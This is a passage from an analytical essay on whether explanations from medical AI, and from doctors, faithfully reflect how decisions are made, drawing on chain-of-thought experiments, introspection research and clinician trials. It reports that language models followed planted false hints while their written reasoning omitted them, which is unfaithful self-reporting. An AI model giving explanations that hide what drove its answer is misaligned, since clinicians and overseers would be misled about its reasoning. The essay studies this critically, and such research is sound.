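It is also unclear what the researchers removed in the paper's worked example. The patient is a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini lists five concepts, three of which count as causal. Two of those three, "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", are conclusions about the baby, and the case as printed mentions neither among her findings.

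### When several findings are each enough

Variation between runs makes removal tests overstate how much models depend on the findings they cite, while redundancy makes the tests understate it. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) points out that removing one step at a time cannot distinguish a step the model didn't need from one that the rest of the question makes redundant.

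A simple interpretable model assesses pneumonia from four findings: a shadow on the X-ray, a fever, crackling sounds in the lungs and a high white cell count. Its log-odds of pneumonia start at −2 and rise by 1.5 for each finding, and it diagnoses pneumonia when the probability is above 50%. Its explanation lists the findings the patient has, and is completely faithful because the model uses every finding on the list and nothing else.

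| Findings present | Probability of pneumonia | Probability after removing one | Does the diagnosis change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98% | 92% | No |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | No |
| 2 | 73% | 38% | Yes |

If the 68-year-old woman has all four findings, removing any one of them leaves the diagnosis the same, so the test counts none of them as causal and the explanation scores 0%. For a patient with only two findings, removing either one changes the diagnosis, so the explanation scores 100%. The scores differ even though the model is the same and its explanation is equally honest in both cases.

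A model is also more likely to be right about the patient with four findings, because that case is clearer. Redundancy alone could therefore make correct answers score lower than wrong ones, even if every explanation were faithful.

Exam questions contain a lot of redundant information. In one example from Afolabi and colleagues, a baby boy has silver hair, large bubbles full of microbes in his white blood cells, and "recurrent bacterial infections". The researchers black out the last phrase, but the next sentence still says that he has been hospitalized several times for bacterial infections. The model loses almost no information, and the silver hair and blood cells point to the right diagnosis anyway.

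Researchers could reduce the problem by removing several findings at once, an approach both papers mention as future work. Four findings give only 15 combinations, and in this example removing any three would reverse the diagnosis. Researchers could also record the probability instead of just the final answer, which would reveal the drop from 98% to 92%.

Even when findings are redundant, the models' explanations may be false. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that language models can reach the same answer by several internal routes at once, and that when researchers block one route, another can take over. The written explanation may describe only one of them. The collection of exam questions has also been public since 2021, so a model may have memorized some of the answers. Removing a finding would then not change the answer, and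 an explanation based on that finding would be false. The figures of about 10% and 23% are compatible with both true and false explanations, so they don't show that 90% or 77% of the cited reasons are invented.

### Hints that go unmentioned

A hint test avoids the redundancy problem because the researchers add the hint themselves and can see whether it changed the answer. In a second experiment with the same 100 questions, Afolabi and colleagues added a line that labeled one option as correct, sometimes correctly and sometimes incorrectly. The table shows the results for false hints.

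| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a false hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude followed the false hint about 80% of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint, so mentioning it didn't prevent the error, though it would at least have warned the reader. The mention rates may be slightly too low, because a program searched the explanations for set phrases such as "based on the hint" and could have missed subtler mentions.

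Adding a line that tells the model the correct answer is a crude test, and a model trained to follow instructions may treat the line as an instruction. But similar hints occur in hospitals. If the referral letter for the woman with the cough says "probably heart failure", a model might adopt that diagnosis and cite her swollen ankles as support. Her doctor would then mistake the model's answer for an independent second opinion.

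In another experiment, a subtler influence had little effect on the models. The researchers showed them three sample questions whose correct answer was always B. When the correct answer to the next question was something else, the models chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. Barez and colleagues write that in 2023 a similar trick lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36%, and that the two models never mentioned it in their explanations.

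An explanation that fails to mention a hint may be incomplete but otherwise true. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a network's computation is spread over many parts working at once, and that any short text has to leave things out. In this experiment, Afolabi and colleagues asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, which leaves little room for a full account.

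Zaman and Srivastava tested their argument on general-knowledge questions, mainly with three small models. The usual standard counts a chain of thought as unfaithful if a hint changed the answer and the text does not mention the hint. By that standard, at least 80% were unfaithful. They then sampled up to 128 responses to each question and calculated how often at least one of a given number of responses would mention the hint. When the hint was that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, at least one of 16 responses from one model mentioned it nearly 90% of the time. For the other two models, the figure stayed below 50%. When the hint was hidden in the formatting of the question, sampling more responses made little difference for any of the three models.

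The 90% figure could arise even if most responses omit the hint. If each response had a 13% chance of mentioning it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be about 89%. A doctor normally reads one explanation, which would omit the hint 87% of the time.

Their other main experiment separated the effect of the hint from the effect of the chain of thought. They took a chain of thought that the model had written after seeing the hint, but that did not mention it, and put it after the original question with the hint removed. The model still became more likely to choose the hinted answer, so the chain of thought itself had influenced the answer.

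But an explanation can influence an answer and still give a false account of how the model reached it. Suppose the referral letter leads the model to write that the woman's heart looks enlarged, when it does not. Another copy of the model that reads this sentence without the letter will also be more likely to diagnose heart failure. The sentence affects the diagnosis, but it does not show that the model wrote it because of the letter.

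Much of the disagreement depends on how complete an explanation must be to count as faithful. Barez and colleagues require a chain of thought to identify all the causally important factors, though not every internal calculation. A hint that reverses the answer is clearly one of these factors. Zaman and Srivastava treat completeness as separate from faithfulness, and claim only that omitting a hint does not by itself prove an explanation unfaithful. They are right that the explanation may contain other true reasons. But the stricter standard is more useful to a doctor when the omitted factor would change how much she trusts the advice, for example if the model copied the diagnosis from a letter.

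### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

Plausibility is much easier to measure than faithfulness, because experts can judge it by reading. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians rate the three models' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted online. Every model averaged between 4.02 and 4.10 for logical consistency on a scale from 1 to 5, including the two that never mentioned the false hints in the other experiment. Physicians can tell by reading an explanation whether it is coherent and medically correct, but not whether the reasoning it describes produced the answer.

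A large hospital study shows how easily people can confuse the two. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the records of 300 patients at a public hospital in Johannesburg, including scans and laboratory results. Pairs of specialists had agreed on a reference diagnosis for each patient. Three language models then scored each model's diagnosis and clinical reasoning from 1 to 5. The diagnosis and reasoning scores had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 means they ranked the cases identically. The researchers conclude that this "rules out superficial pattern-matching diagnosis".

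A high correlation between explanation scores and diagnostic accuracy doesn't show that the stated reasoning contributed to the diagnoses. Suppose a model recognises diseases by pattern-matching alone and then writes a textbook justification for whichever disease it has picked. The justification will be sensible and score well when the diagnosis is right, but will score badly when the diagnosis is wrong because it supports the wrong disease. The scores would then correlate highly with accuracy.

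The scoring may also have strengthened the correlation. The same jury gave both scores and could see the specialists' diagnosis while scoring, so a wrong diagnosis may have lowered its score for the reasoning too. The jury did not see the patient's records, so it could not check whether the reasoning described the patient accurately. The result is good evidence that right diagnoses usually come with plausible reasons, which is useful to a doctor who wants to learn from the model or check its argument, but it is not evidence of whether those reasons are faithful.

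An accident in the same study gave better evidence of what the models relied on. Bassett and colleagues first supplied the radiologists' written reports as images too small to read, along with the scans. When they reran the cases with readable reports, six of the seven models they compared scored higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall score rose from 2.90 to 3.28 out of 5. So most of the models were getting some of their diagnoses from the radiologist's words, even when they had the scan. A reader would not learn this from an explanation that mentioned only what "the scan shows", or from a high score for reasoning.

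Researchers who build medical systems often treat plausible reasoning as faithful. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 about chain-of-thought methods, with extra checks for medicine, law and finance, and autonomous robots. In 217 of the papers, the method or the safety argument depended on the written reasoning accurately describing the model's computation. This was true of 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

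### Finding faults with an imperfect map

An explanation that is too unreliable to justify a single diagnosis can still help developers find a fault in a model, because they can test what it suggests. In 2020, many groups published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays very accurately. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) investigated such networks in *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*. The training images of patients with COVID-19 came from different sources than the images of patients without it, so a network could score well by recognising where an X-ray came from.

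The researchers made saliency maps for their networks. The maps often highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image and the letters that radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side. As a second kind of explanation, the researchers trained another network to alter X-rays so that negative images looked positive, and vice versa. This network changed the lettering and borders as well as the lungs.

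These results needed checking, since a map can colour an area that the network ignores. DeGrave and colleagues edited the X-rays, for example by swapping the side markers between images, and found that the networks' predictions changed. The networks also did much worse on X-rays from other hospitals. That test could have revealed the failure without any map, but the maps helped to explain it, and a developer needs to know the cause to fix the training data.

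This approach works best when someone can see and recognise the irrelevant feature. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether common kinds of explanation would expose irrelevant signals that networks had been trained to rely on. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't already know what to look for, especially if the signal was subtle, such as a slight blur in the background. A saliency map that colours only the lungs therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned to recognise the disease. Saliency maps also sometimes suggested that a network relied on an irrelevant signal when it did not.

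## What happens when experts must explain themselves

Hinton defended opaque models partly by claiming that people mostly can't explain themselves either. If that is true of doctors, a hospital that requires faithful explanations from a model is asking for something its own doctors can't give. Psychologists have studied both whether the reasons people give are the real ones and whether putting a judgment into words makes it worse.

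### Stockings and swapped photographs

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, without telling them that the pairs were identical. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had played a part when asked directly.

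Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the causes of their judgments. Someone who has to give a reason looks for a plausible cause and reports it. The report is correct whenever the plausible cause is also the real one, as when a man says he dislikes a stranger because the stranger has just hit him.

Another of their experiments tested this idea more directly. Participants read a file about a woman and judged how intelligent, likable, sympathetic and flexible she was. The files differed in up to five facts, so the researchers could calculate how much each fact shifted the judgments. They asked participants how much each fact had influenced them, and asked observers who had not read any file to guess. For intelligence, the participants' reports correlated at 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses did just as well, at 0.98. For liking, sympathy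 and flexibility, the participants' reports were inaccurate, with correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the observers' guesses were about as inaccurate.

Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed counting a report as evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Later critics objected to their statistics, reanalysed the data from the experiment with the files, and concluded that the participants did have some access to their own reasons.

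The stocking experiment has weaknesses too. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may have denied the effect of position because admitting it would have made them look silly. The researchers also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article, objects that introspection is about the process of deciding, not about what caused that process, so a shopper who misses the effect of position has not failed at introspection. That may defend introspection, but it doesn't help a patient who asks why her doctor recommended surgery, because she wants to know what caused the recommendation.

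Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to catch people giving false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph that the person had not chosen and asked for the reasons for the choice. People noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. In most of the others, they defended a choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found them as detailed, confident and emotional as explanations of real choices.

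Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap and keep quiet. They showed 41 people pairs of colour photographs on a computer and swapped the chosen picture eight times. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time, but afterwards they correctly identified 84%, including more than four-fifths of those they had not reported. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures they did not report. The evidence was weaker in a second experiment, which tested 23 people with photographs of faces, as the original study had done. These participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported, so some of them may really have missed the others.

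This changes the explanation of the original result more than its importance for medicine. Ten of the 41 people never reported a swap, and eight of those ten said afterwards that they had given reasons for pictures they had not picked. Most of the ten had assumed that the swaps were part of the experiment. They knew what they had chosen, but the reasons they gave were still false, and a listener could not have detected this.

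### The cues doctors name and the cues they use

Researchers can find out what influences a doctor by asking her to judge descriptions of imaginary patients who vary in age, temperature and other cues. A regression then estimates how much weight she gives each cue. Suppose a doctor estimates the chance of pneumonia for 40 such patients. On average, her estimate is 10 percentage points higher when the patient has a fever and 25 points higher when the patient is over 65. If she says fever matters more than age, her account does not match her estimates.

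*Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability* used this method with Irish general practitioners and patients with chronic low back pain. The doctors gave more weight to biomedical signs when judging case severity, and more to motivation and self-esteem when judging the risk of future disability. Their judgements of future disability were also less consistent. These weights can test the doctors' self-knowledge only if someone also asks the doctors which cues they think they use.

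Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed comparisons of this kind in 1971. Most participants were stockbrokers or clinical psychologists, and the psychologists diagnosed patients from their scores on a personality questionnaire. According to Nisbett and Wilson, every study that allowed a comparison found serious discrepancies between the weights people reported and the weights they used. But almost all the studies also found some agreement, which Nisbett and Wilson thought remarkable because they had found so little elsewhere.

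Nisbett and Wilson attributed the agreement between clinicians' accounts and their decisions to training. Psychologists learn that a high score on the schizophrenia scale indicates severe illness, so a psychologist can name that cue correctly by remembering the textbook, without observing her own thinking. To test for this, Nisbett and Wilson suggested asking each clinician to guess how much weight an average colleague would give each cue. If that guess predicts her decisions as well as her account of her own weights does, her account shows only that she knows the rules of her profession.

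This is a reasonable control, but a patient may not care how the doctor came to know her reasons, as long as she reports them correctly. Medical training could make doctors' explanations more faithful by teaching them to use the same cues they later cite. It would help much less with influences that doctors aren't taught to use, such as the order in which they see patients.

The inferred weights are not a perfect record of a doctor's thinking either. *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, a plan for a study of this kind, notes that a linear model can predict a physician's judgments accurately without necessarily showing what the physician was thinking. For example, if a doctor worries about fever only in old people, a regression with no term for the combination of fever and age would divide its effect between the two, and her honest account would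 appear wrong.

A doctor's conclusion may also bias how she judges the evidence she cites for it. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians gave a first diagnosis and then asked for further information. The more certain they were at the start, the less information they requested and the more strongly they thought it supported their diagnosis. They may have been certain because the diagnosis was a good one, but physicians who had received diagnostic suggestions also rated the information as more supportive than those who had not, by about 0.4 points on a 0-to-10 scale. An explanation written at the end would include that slightly inflated view of the evidence.

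### Describing a face and then failing to recognise it

Even a doctor who gives her reasons honestly might judge less well because she has put them into words. The evidence comes mainly from verbal overshadowing, an effect that Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler reported and named in 1990. *Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* (Defrasne Ait-Said, Maquestiaux and Didierjean, 2014) summarises the original experiment. Participants watched a short video of a bank robbery and then read for 20 minutes. Half of them then had five minutes to describe the robber's face in detail, while the others did a word puzzle. When everyone tried to pick the robber out of eight photographs, 64% of the puzzle group succeeded, compared with 38% of those who had described him.

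Later studies often found a smaller effect or none, so a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment following a plan fixed in advance. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, found that describing the robber immediately after the video lowered correct identifications by 4 percentage points, while describing him after a 20-minute delay, as in the original experiment, lowered them by 16. The effect therefore seems real, although probably smaller than the 26 points first reported.

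*Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* (Hatano, Ueno and colleagues, 2015) compares two mechanisms that psychologists have proposed for this effect. On the recoding account, describing a face damages the memory of it. A witness who writes "slanted eyes, long nose" partly replaces a detailed image with a crude one, then compares the photographs with that. In support of this account, the harm was greater when experimenters pressed people to write as much as they could, even if they were unsure, and smaller when experimenters warned them to include only details they were confident about.

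On the processing-shift account, the memory stays intact but the witness stops using it properly. People recognise faces as wholes, but describing a face makes them think about one feature at a time, and they keep doing this when they look at the photographs. The best evidence for this account is that describing a different face, such as a parent's, also makes people worse at recognising the robber, which is hard to explain as damage to their memory of him.

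Hatano and colleagues built a small neural network to check whether recoding could explain that result as well. The network learned to recognise drawings of faces and to label their features, but its labels were coarser than the drawings, so big slanted eyes and small slanted eyes got the same label. When the researchers activated labels that fitted both the familiar and the new faces before a test, accuracy fell to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. When the labels fitted only the familiar faces, accuracy was 66%, no worse than without labels. Activating the labels of an irrelevant face also reduced accuracy to 50%. So recoding can explain the result, although a simulation with 64 simple drawings can't establish that human memory works this way.

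The simulation suggests that a description is most likely to do harm when it fits several conditions. "A shadow in the lower right lung" could describe pneumonia, a partly collapsed lung or some tumours. A doctor who relied on those words instead of on what she saw would lose the details that distinguish the three. A concept bottleneck loses information in much the same way when its list of findings is too short.

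Verbal overshadowing, as Hatano and colleagues use the term, affects the memory of something the person can no longer see. Unlike the witness, a radiologist who dictates a report normally has the X-ray in front of her and can look again. The effect is more relevant to a doctor who describes a patient's walk or skin colour after leaving the bedside. It also can't harm a decision that has already been made, so a hospital that collects reasons afterwards avoids the effect unless the doctor uses her description to reconsider.

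Some evidence suggests that analysing reasons can also distort a choice. *Thinking about thinking* (Mega and Volz, 2014) describes a 1991 experiment in which Wilson and Schooler asked college students to choose courses. Students who first analysed why they preferred some courses agreed less with experts' ratings than students who simply chose. Mega and Volz conclude that deliberate reflection sometimes disrupts a good intuitive response instead of correcting a bad one. But a course that experts rate highly may not suit a particular student, whereas a diagnosis has a correct answer. Disagreeing with the experts is therefore weaker evidence of a worse decision than failing to recognise a robber.

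### When people see more than they can say

Verbal overshadowing affects some people more than others, and the differences are useful for thinking about doctors. Defrasne Ait-Said and colleagues tested 92 adults, who had never fenced, fenced recreationally twice a week, or were experts such as instructors and top-level competitors. Each person watched a silent clip of fencing movements, about three seconds long, four times. For the next five minutes, half of each group wrote a description precise enough for someone else to identify the clip, while the other half did a word puzzle. Everyone then tried to pick out the clip from among three variations of it. They did this for seven clips, and the table shows how often they were right.

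| Group | After a word puzzle | After writing a description |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 70% | 90% |
| Recreational fencers | 93% | 81% |
| Experts | 97% | 96% |

Describing the movements in writing helped novices, harmed recreational fencers and made no difference to experts. The researchers attribute this to differences between what people can notice and what they can describe. Recreational fencers have learned to notice fine differences between movements but don't yet have precise words for them, so their descriptions are cruder than their memories. Experts can both notice and describe these differences. Novices can do neither, but writing helps them because it forces them to break the sequence into parts.

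Each half of each group had only 15 or 16 people, and the loss for the recreational fencers was less than one clip in seven. The experts scored so close to perfect that the test could not have shown a benefit. But an earlier study of wine found a similar pattern, in which describing the taste made amateur wine drinkers worse at recognizing a wine but did not harm novices or connoisseurs.

A study of mushroom recognition provides better evidence that the gap is the cause, because the researchers created the gap themselves. They trained some participants to sort photographs of mushrooms quickly and gave others a lecture on the visible features. Describing a mushroom then made the first group worse at recognizing it and the second group better.

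If this explanation carries over to medicine, the doctors most at risk of judging worse when they explain themselves are those who have seen many cases but have little vocabulary for them. An experienced radiologist may lose no accuracy, because she has spent years dictating reports in precise terms. A general practitioner who can often tell at a glance that a child is seriously ill, but can't say how, might lose more. These predictions come from experiments on fencing, wine and mushrooms, and need testing on diagnoses.

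### Feature lists and reflection in diagnosis

Medical teachers often tell students to describe everything they see before they diagnose. In *Effects of visual art observation on technical skills in novice healthcare learners*, Matsumoto (2026) reviewed 18 studies of courses that teach students and junior staff to observe by having them describe works of art. The more reliable studies found that learners listed more signs in medical images after the courses, but none of the evidence showed that they diagnosed more accurately.

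Matsumoto's explanation is that novices don't know which signs matter. In one experiment, people without medical training usually misread electrocardiograms because they failed to discard irrelevant features. Experienced general practitioners can reach the right diagnosis without finding every feature of the disease, because they quickly think of likely diagnoses and look for evidence that distinguishes between them. A longer list gives novices more to sort through and experts details they may not need.

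In a study that Matsumoto describes, Ellen Kok and colleagues tested whether medical students read chest X-rays better when they search them systematically. One group learned to inspect each X-ray in a fixed order, another mentally divided it into nine squares and checked each one, and a third looked at whatever attracted their attention. The two systematic methods took somewhat longer, though not significantly so, and did not improve performance. This suggests that a checklist would not help novices much, but it is not evidence of harm, and the students who searched systematically did not have to give reasons for their readings.

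Research on skin disease bears more directly on explanation. Learners using the ABCD rule for melanoma check a mole's asymmetry, border, colour and diameter. Matsumoto cites experiments in which teaching novices such rules had little effect on their accuracy, whereas showing them benign and malignant cases side by side enabled them to detect melanoma without any rule. *Using Comprehensive Feature Lists to Bias Medical Diagnosis* (2004), by Cheryl Kulatunga-Moruzi, Lee Brooks and Geoffrey Norman, reports that a full written list of a lesion's features can lead to a wrong diagnosis. A list gives a trivial feature as much space as a decisive one, and it cannot easily convey how the features look together.

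Sílvia Mamede and colleagues found the opposite with a different kind of explanation in *Effects of Reflective Practice on the Accuracy of Medical Diagnoses* (2008). They had 42 internal medicine residents (doctors in specialist training) diagnose 16 written cases. For some cases, the residents gave the first diagnosis that came to mind. For others, they wrote down which findings supported their first diagnosis, which counted against it, and which they would have expected but did not see. They then did the same for alternative diagnoses before deciding. Reflection made them more accurate on complex and unusual cases but made no difference on simple ones.

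Two differences between the experiments probably account for much of the conflict. Mamede's residents worked from written descriptions of patients, so they had no visual impression that putting the case into words could spoil. Her procedure also made them compare diagnoses and look for evidence against the one they favoured, instead of listing whatever findings were present. Matsumoto says experts already do something close to this. Language models showed a similar contrast between reasoning freely and writing out the findings first.

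Experts gain speed by recognising patterns, but this can also make them miss things. Matsumoto cites a study in which many expert radiologists overlooked a picture of a gorilla that researchers had inserted into chest CT scans. Requiring radiologists to account for the whole scan might catch some such oversights, even if it doesn't help in ordinary cases. Studies linking longer viewing times to more expert errors are weak evidence against this, because difficult scans take longer to read and are also easier to get wrong.

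This evidence therefore gives little support to a rule that every doctor must justify every diagnosis. For the 68-year-old woman with a cough, fever and a clear shadow on her X-ray, reflection would probably change nothing. It would be more useful if her fever persisted despite antibiotics and the doctor had to consider why the first diagnosis might be wrong.

### The same tasks for language models

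In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues asked whether using a chain of thought hurts language models' performance on tasks where thinking in words hurts people's performance. They adapted six such tasks from psychology and tested models with and without a chain of thought.

On three of the tasks, models did worse with written reasoning, as people do. One task was to learn from examples which strings of letters followed a hidden set of rules, then classify new strings. People often pick up such patterns better when they don't try to work out the rules. GPT-4o classified 87.5% of the strings correctly when it answered at once and 64.4% when it reasoned first. On a smaller set of strings, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering, scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o without reasoning.

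Another task was modelled on verbal overshadowing. Models that accept images were shown a face and had to pick out another picture of the same person from faces that all fitted the same brief description. All six models tested did worse when they reasoned first. In the third task, models had to learn labels for a set of vehicles, and a simple rule gave the right label for most but not all of them. GPT-4o needed an average of 2.9 passes through the set to learn every label when it answered directly and 12.5 when it reasoned first, apparently because it kept returning to the simple rule.

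On the other three tasks, reasoning did not affect the models the way it affects people. Explaining a statement can make people worse at noticing that it contradicts another, but written reasoning often helped the models notice. People are better at judging how far a glass of water can tilt before it spills when they imagine the movement than when they reason about it, while reasoning had no consistent effect on the models. People choosing between apartments with long lists of features can do worse if they deliberate, because they can't keep all the features in mind. The models had the whole list in their input, and reasoning tended to help them.

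Liu and colleagues suggest that the human results are a useful guide only where people and models have similar limitations. Models don't share people's weak memory, for example, or the bodily experience that helps people imagine tilting a glass. The models' loss of accuracy on faces is harder to interpret, since they may simply have described the faces badly. The researchers chose tasks on which they expected reasoning to do harm, and none was medical. The models they tested date from 2024, before the stronger ones that gained accuracy from reasoning about radiology cases.

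### Should models meet a higher standard than doctors?

Research on introspection gives some support to Hinton's comparison, and philosophers have argued about what follows from it. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argue that people hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. Nobody asks a judge or a doctor to describe the neurons behind a decision. People accept an everyday account of what the decision-maker believed and was trying to achieve, and Zerilli and colleagues think explanations from algorithms should aim for the same level.

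Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a double standard in their reply, *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022). They argue that in some situations people should require more transparency from an algorithm than from a human, and discuss automated transport as an example.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that requiring a trace of every calculation in a network would be excessive and useless to a patient. But everyday reasons are acceptable from a doctor partly because of facts about doctors that may not apply to models, and any comparison between doctors and models must account for those facts.

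A radiologist shares concepts and training with her colleagues. When she says she diagnosed pneumonia because of a shadow in the lower right lung, they can look at the shadow, and they have good grounds to think she looked at it too. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, her explanation is a guess about what would plausibly lead a radiologist to that diagnosis, and it is likely to be correct because she is a radiologist. A language model trained on radiologists' writing can produce the same explanation, but its diagnosis may depend on the letters that a portable X-ray machine prints in the corner of the image. So guessing at a plausible reason can be fairly reliable for a person and unreliable for a model.

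This advantage is limited to causes that doctors recognise. A radiologist is no more likely than a shopper to report that she preferred a diagnosis because of its position in a list. Her colleagues would not think of it either, so such influences are hard to correct in people too.

Before treating patients alone, a doctor must pass examinations and complete supervised practice, and her licence is evidence that she can handle cases her examiners never showed her. People who can diagnose pneumonia usually have many other abilities, such as noticing that an X-ray is upside down. A model may do well on a test set without any of those other abilities. Until there is comparable evidence that the model is competent, a hospital has reason to ask for more information about how it works. That reason weakens as evidence accumulates, and it does not by itself favour explanations over further tests.

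A doctor is also answerable for her decisions. A patient can question her further, and she can admit a mistake, change her practice, apologise or lose her licence. Her reasons also commit her to treating similar patients consistently. If she says that she withheld a drug because of a patient's kidneys, a colleague can ask why she gave it to another patient with the same kidney function. A model's explanation carries no such commitment unless someone checks the model for this consistency. The patient can still hold the hospital responsible for choosing the model and the developer responsible for building it. To answer for the model, the hospital and developer may need a record of its failures more than a reason for each prediction.

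A doctor's reasoning is harder to test than a model's. To find out whether a doctor relies on age, a researcher has to write dozens of imaginary cases, and the doctor may tire of them or guess their purpose. The doctor also can't forget a patient and judge the same case afresh with the fever removed. A model can process thousands of altered cases in an afternoon and can judge each one without any memory of the others. People therefore have to rely more on a doctor's account of her reasons than on a model's account of its own.

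This is a better argument for a double standard than the claim that human explanations are trustworthy. More evidence is available about a model than about a doctor, and an error in one model can reach every hospital that uses it, whereas a doctor's mistaken habit mostly affects her own patients. These are reasons to ask for more evidence about a model, but not to require it to write a convincing explanation.

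## Experiments with clinicians who see explanations

Requiring explanations could still be worthwhile if they led doctors to better decisions. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) make this case in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, replying to the philosopher Alex London, who called a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" because less accurate models put patients at risk. They argue that a model's accuracy helps patients only through what clinicians do with its output. Clinicians may avoid a system they can't understand, or keep rejecting its advice even after seeing it do well, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. A less accurate but interpretable system could therefore be better for patients than a more accurate opaque one.

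For example, suppose a doctor working alone diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly. An opaque model is right about 24 of the 30 patients she misdiagnosed but wrong about 4 of the others, so it is 90% accurate. If she switches to its answer in half of these 28 cases, she gains 12 correct diagnoses and loses 2, for a total of 80. An interpretable model is right about 20 of the patients she misdiagnosed but wrong about 5 of the others, so it is 85% accurate. If she switches to its answer in 80% of these 25 cases, she gains 16 correct diagnoses and loses 4, for a total of 82.

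She gets more patients right with the interpretable model here only because she follows it more often. If a good record at her own hospital persuaded her to follow the opaque model 80% of the time too, she would get about 86 patients right. Reasons have an advantage over a good record only if they help her tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones.

Researchers show clinicians the same predictions with and without an explanation, so that any difference in their decisions comes from the explanation. Some of the predictions have to be wrong, because if all of them were correct, anything that made clinicians more inclined to agree, including a false explanation, would improve their accuracy. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the paper acknowledges that its participants received only correct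 advice.

This design tests only part of the argument, because it holds the prediction fixed, whereas Hatherley and colleagues compare two different models. They are also sceptical of post-hoc explanations, and point out that a highlighted area on a scan gives a physician little reason to accept a result she disagrees with.

### Biased models and highlighted bones

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read short written cases, or vignettes, that gave the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease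 was a cause. Accuracy was the share of all these assessments that were correct, according to The Hospitalist.

Everyone first saw two vignettes without AI, and their baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The researchers then randomly assigned 231 people to see a model's predictions alone and 226 to see the predictions with a saliency map. Each person saw six more vignettes, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave patients aged 80 or over a high chance of pneumonia. A co-author told Axios that another tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people and that its maps highlighted body fat (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023).

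| Prediction shown | Change in accuracy from baseline, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The maps did not reliably protect clinicians from the biased models. Accuracy was 2.3 points higher with a map than without one, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the maps may have prevented more than half of the loss in accuracy or made it slightly worse.

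Clinicians with maps did slightly better under both models, so the experiment provides no evidence that explanations made decisions worse overall. If the table's estimates are accurate, a model without explanations does more good than harm as long as fewer than about 20% of its predictions are biased in this way. With explanations, the limit is about 33%. But the estimates are too uncertain to establish that the limits differ.

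The failure is more telling because the maps were broadly faithful to the model. The researchers had trained the supposed pneumonia model to predict age, and its maps coloured the bones, whose density changes with age. In one published example, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the map clearly marked areas outside the lungs. Sarah Jabbour, the first author, said that the clinician has to understand what the explanation means. A doctor can't tell from a coloured collarbone that the model is estimating age. Developers who see such a map can alter the X-ray and run the network again, as the researchers who studied COVID-19 detectors did, but a clinician reading a single case has to guess.

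### Doses and kinds of explanation

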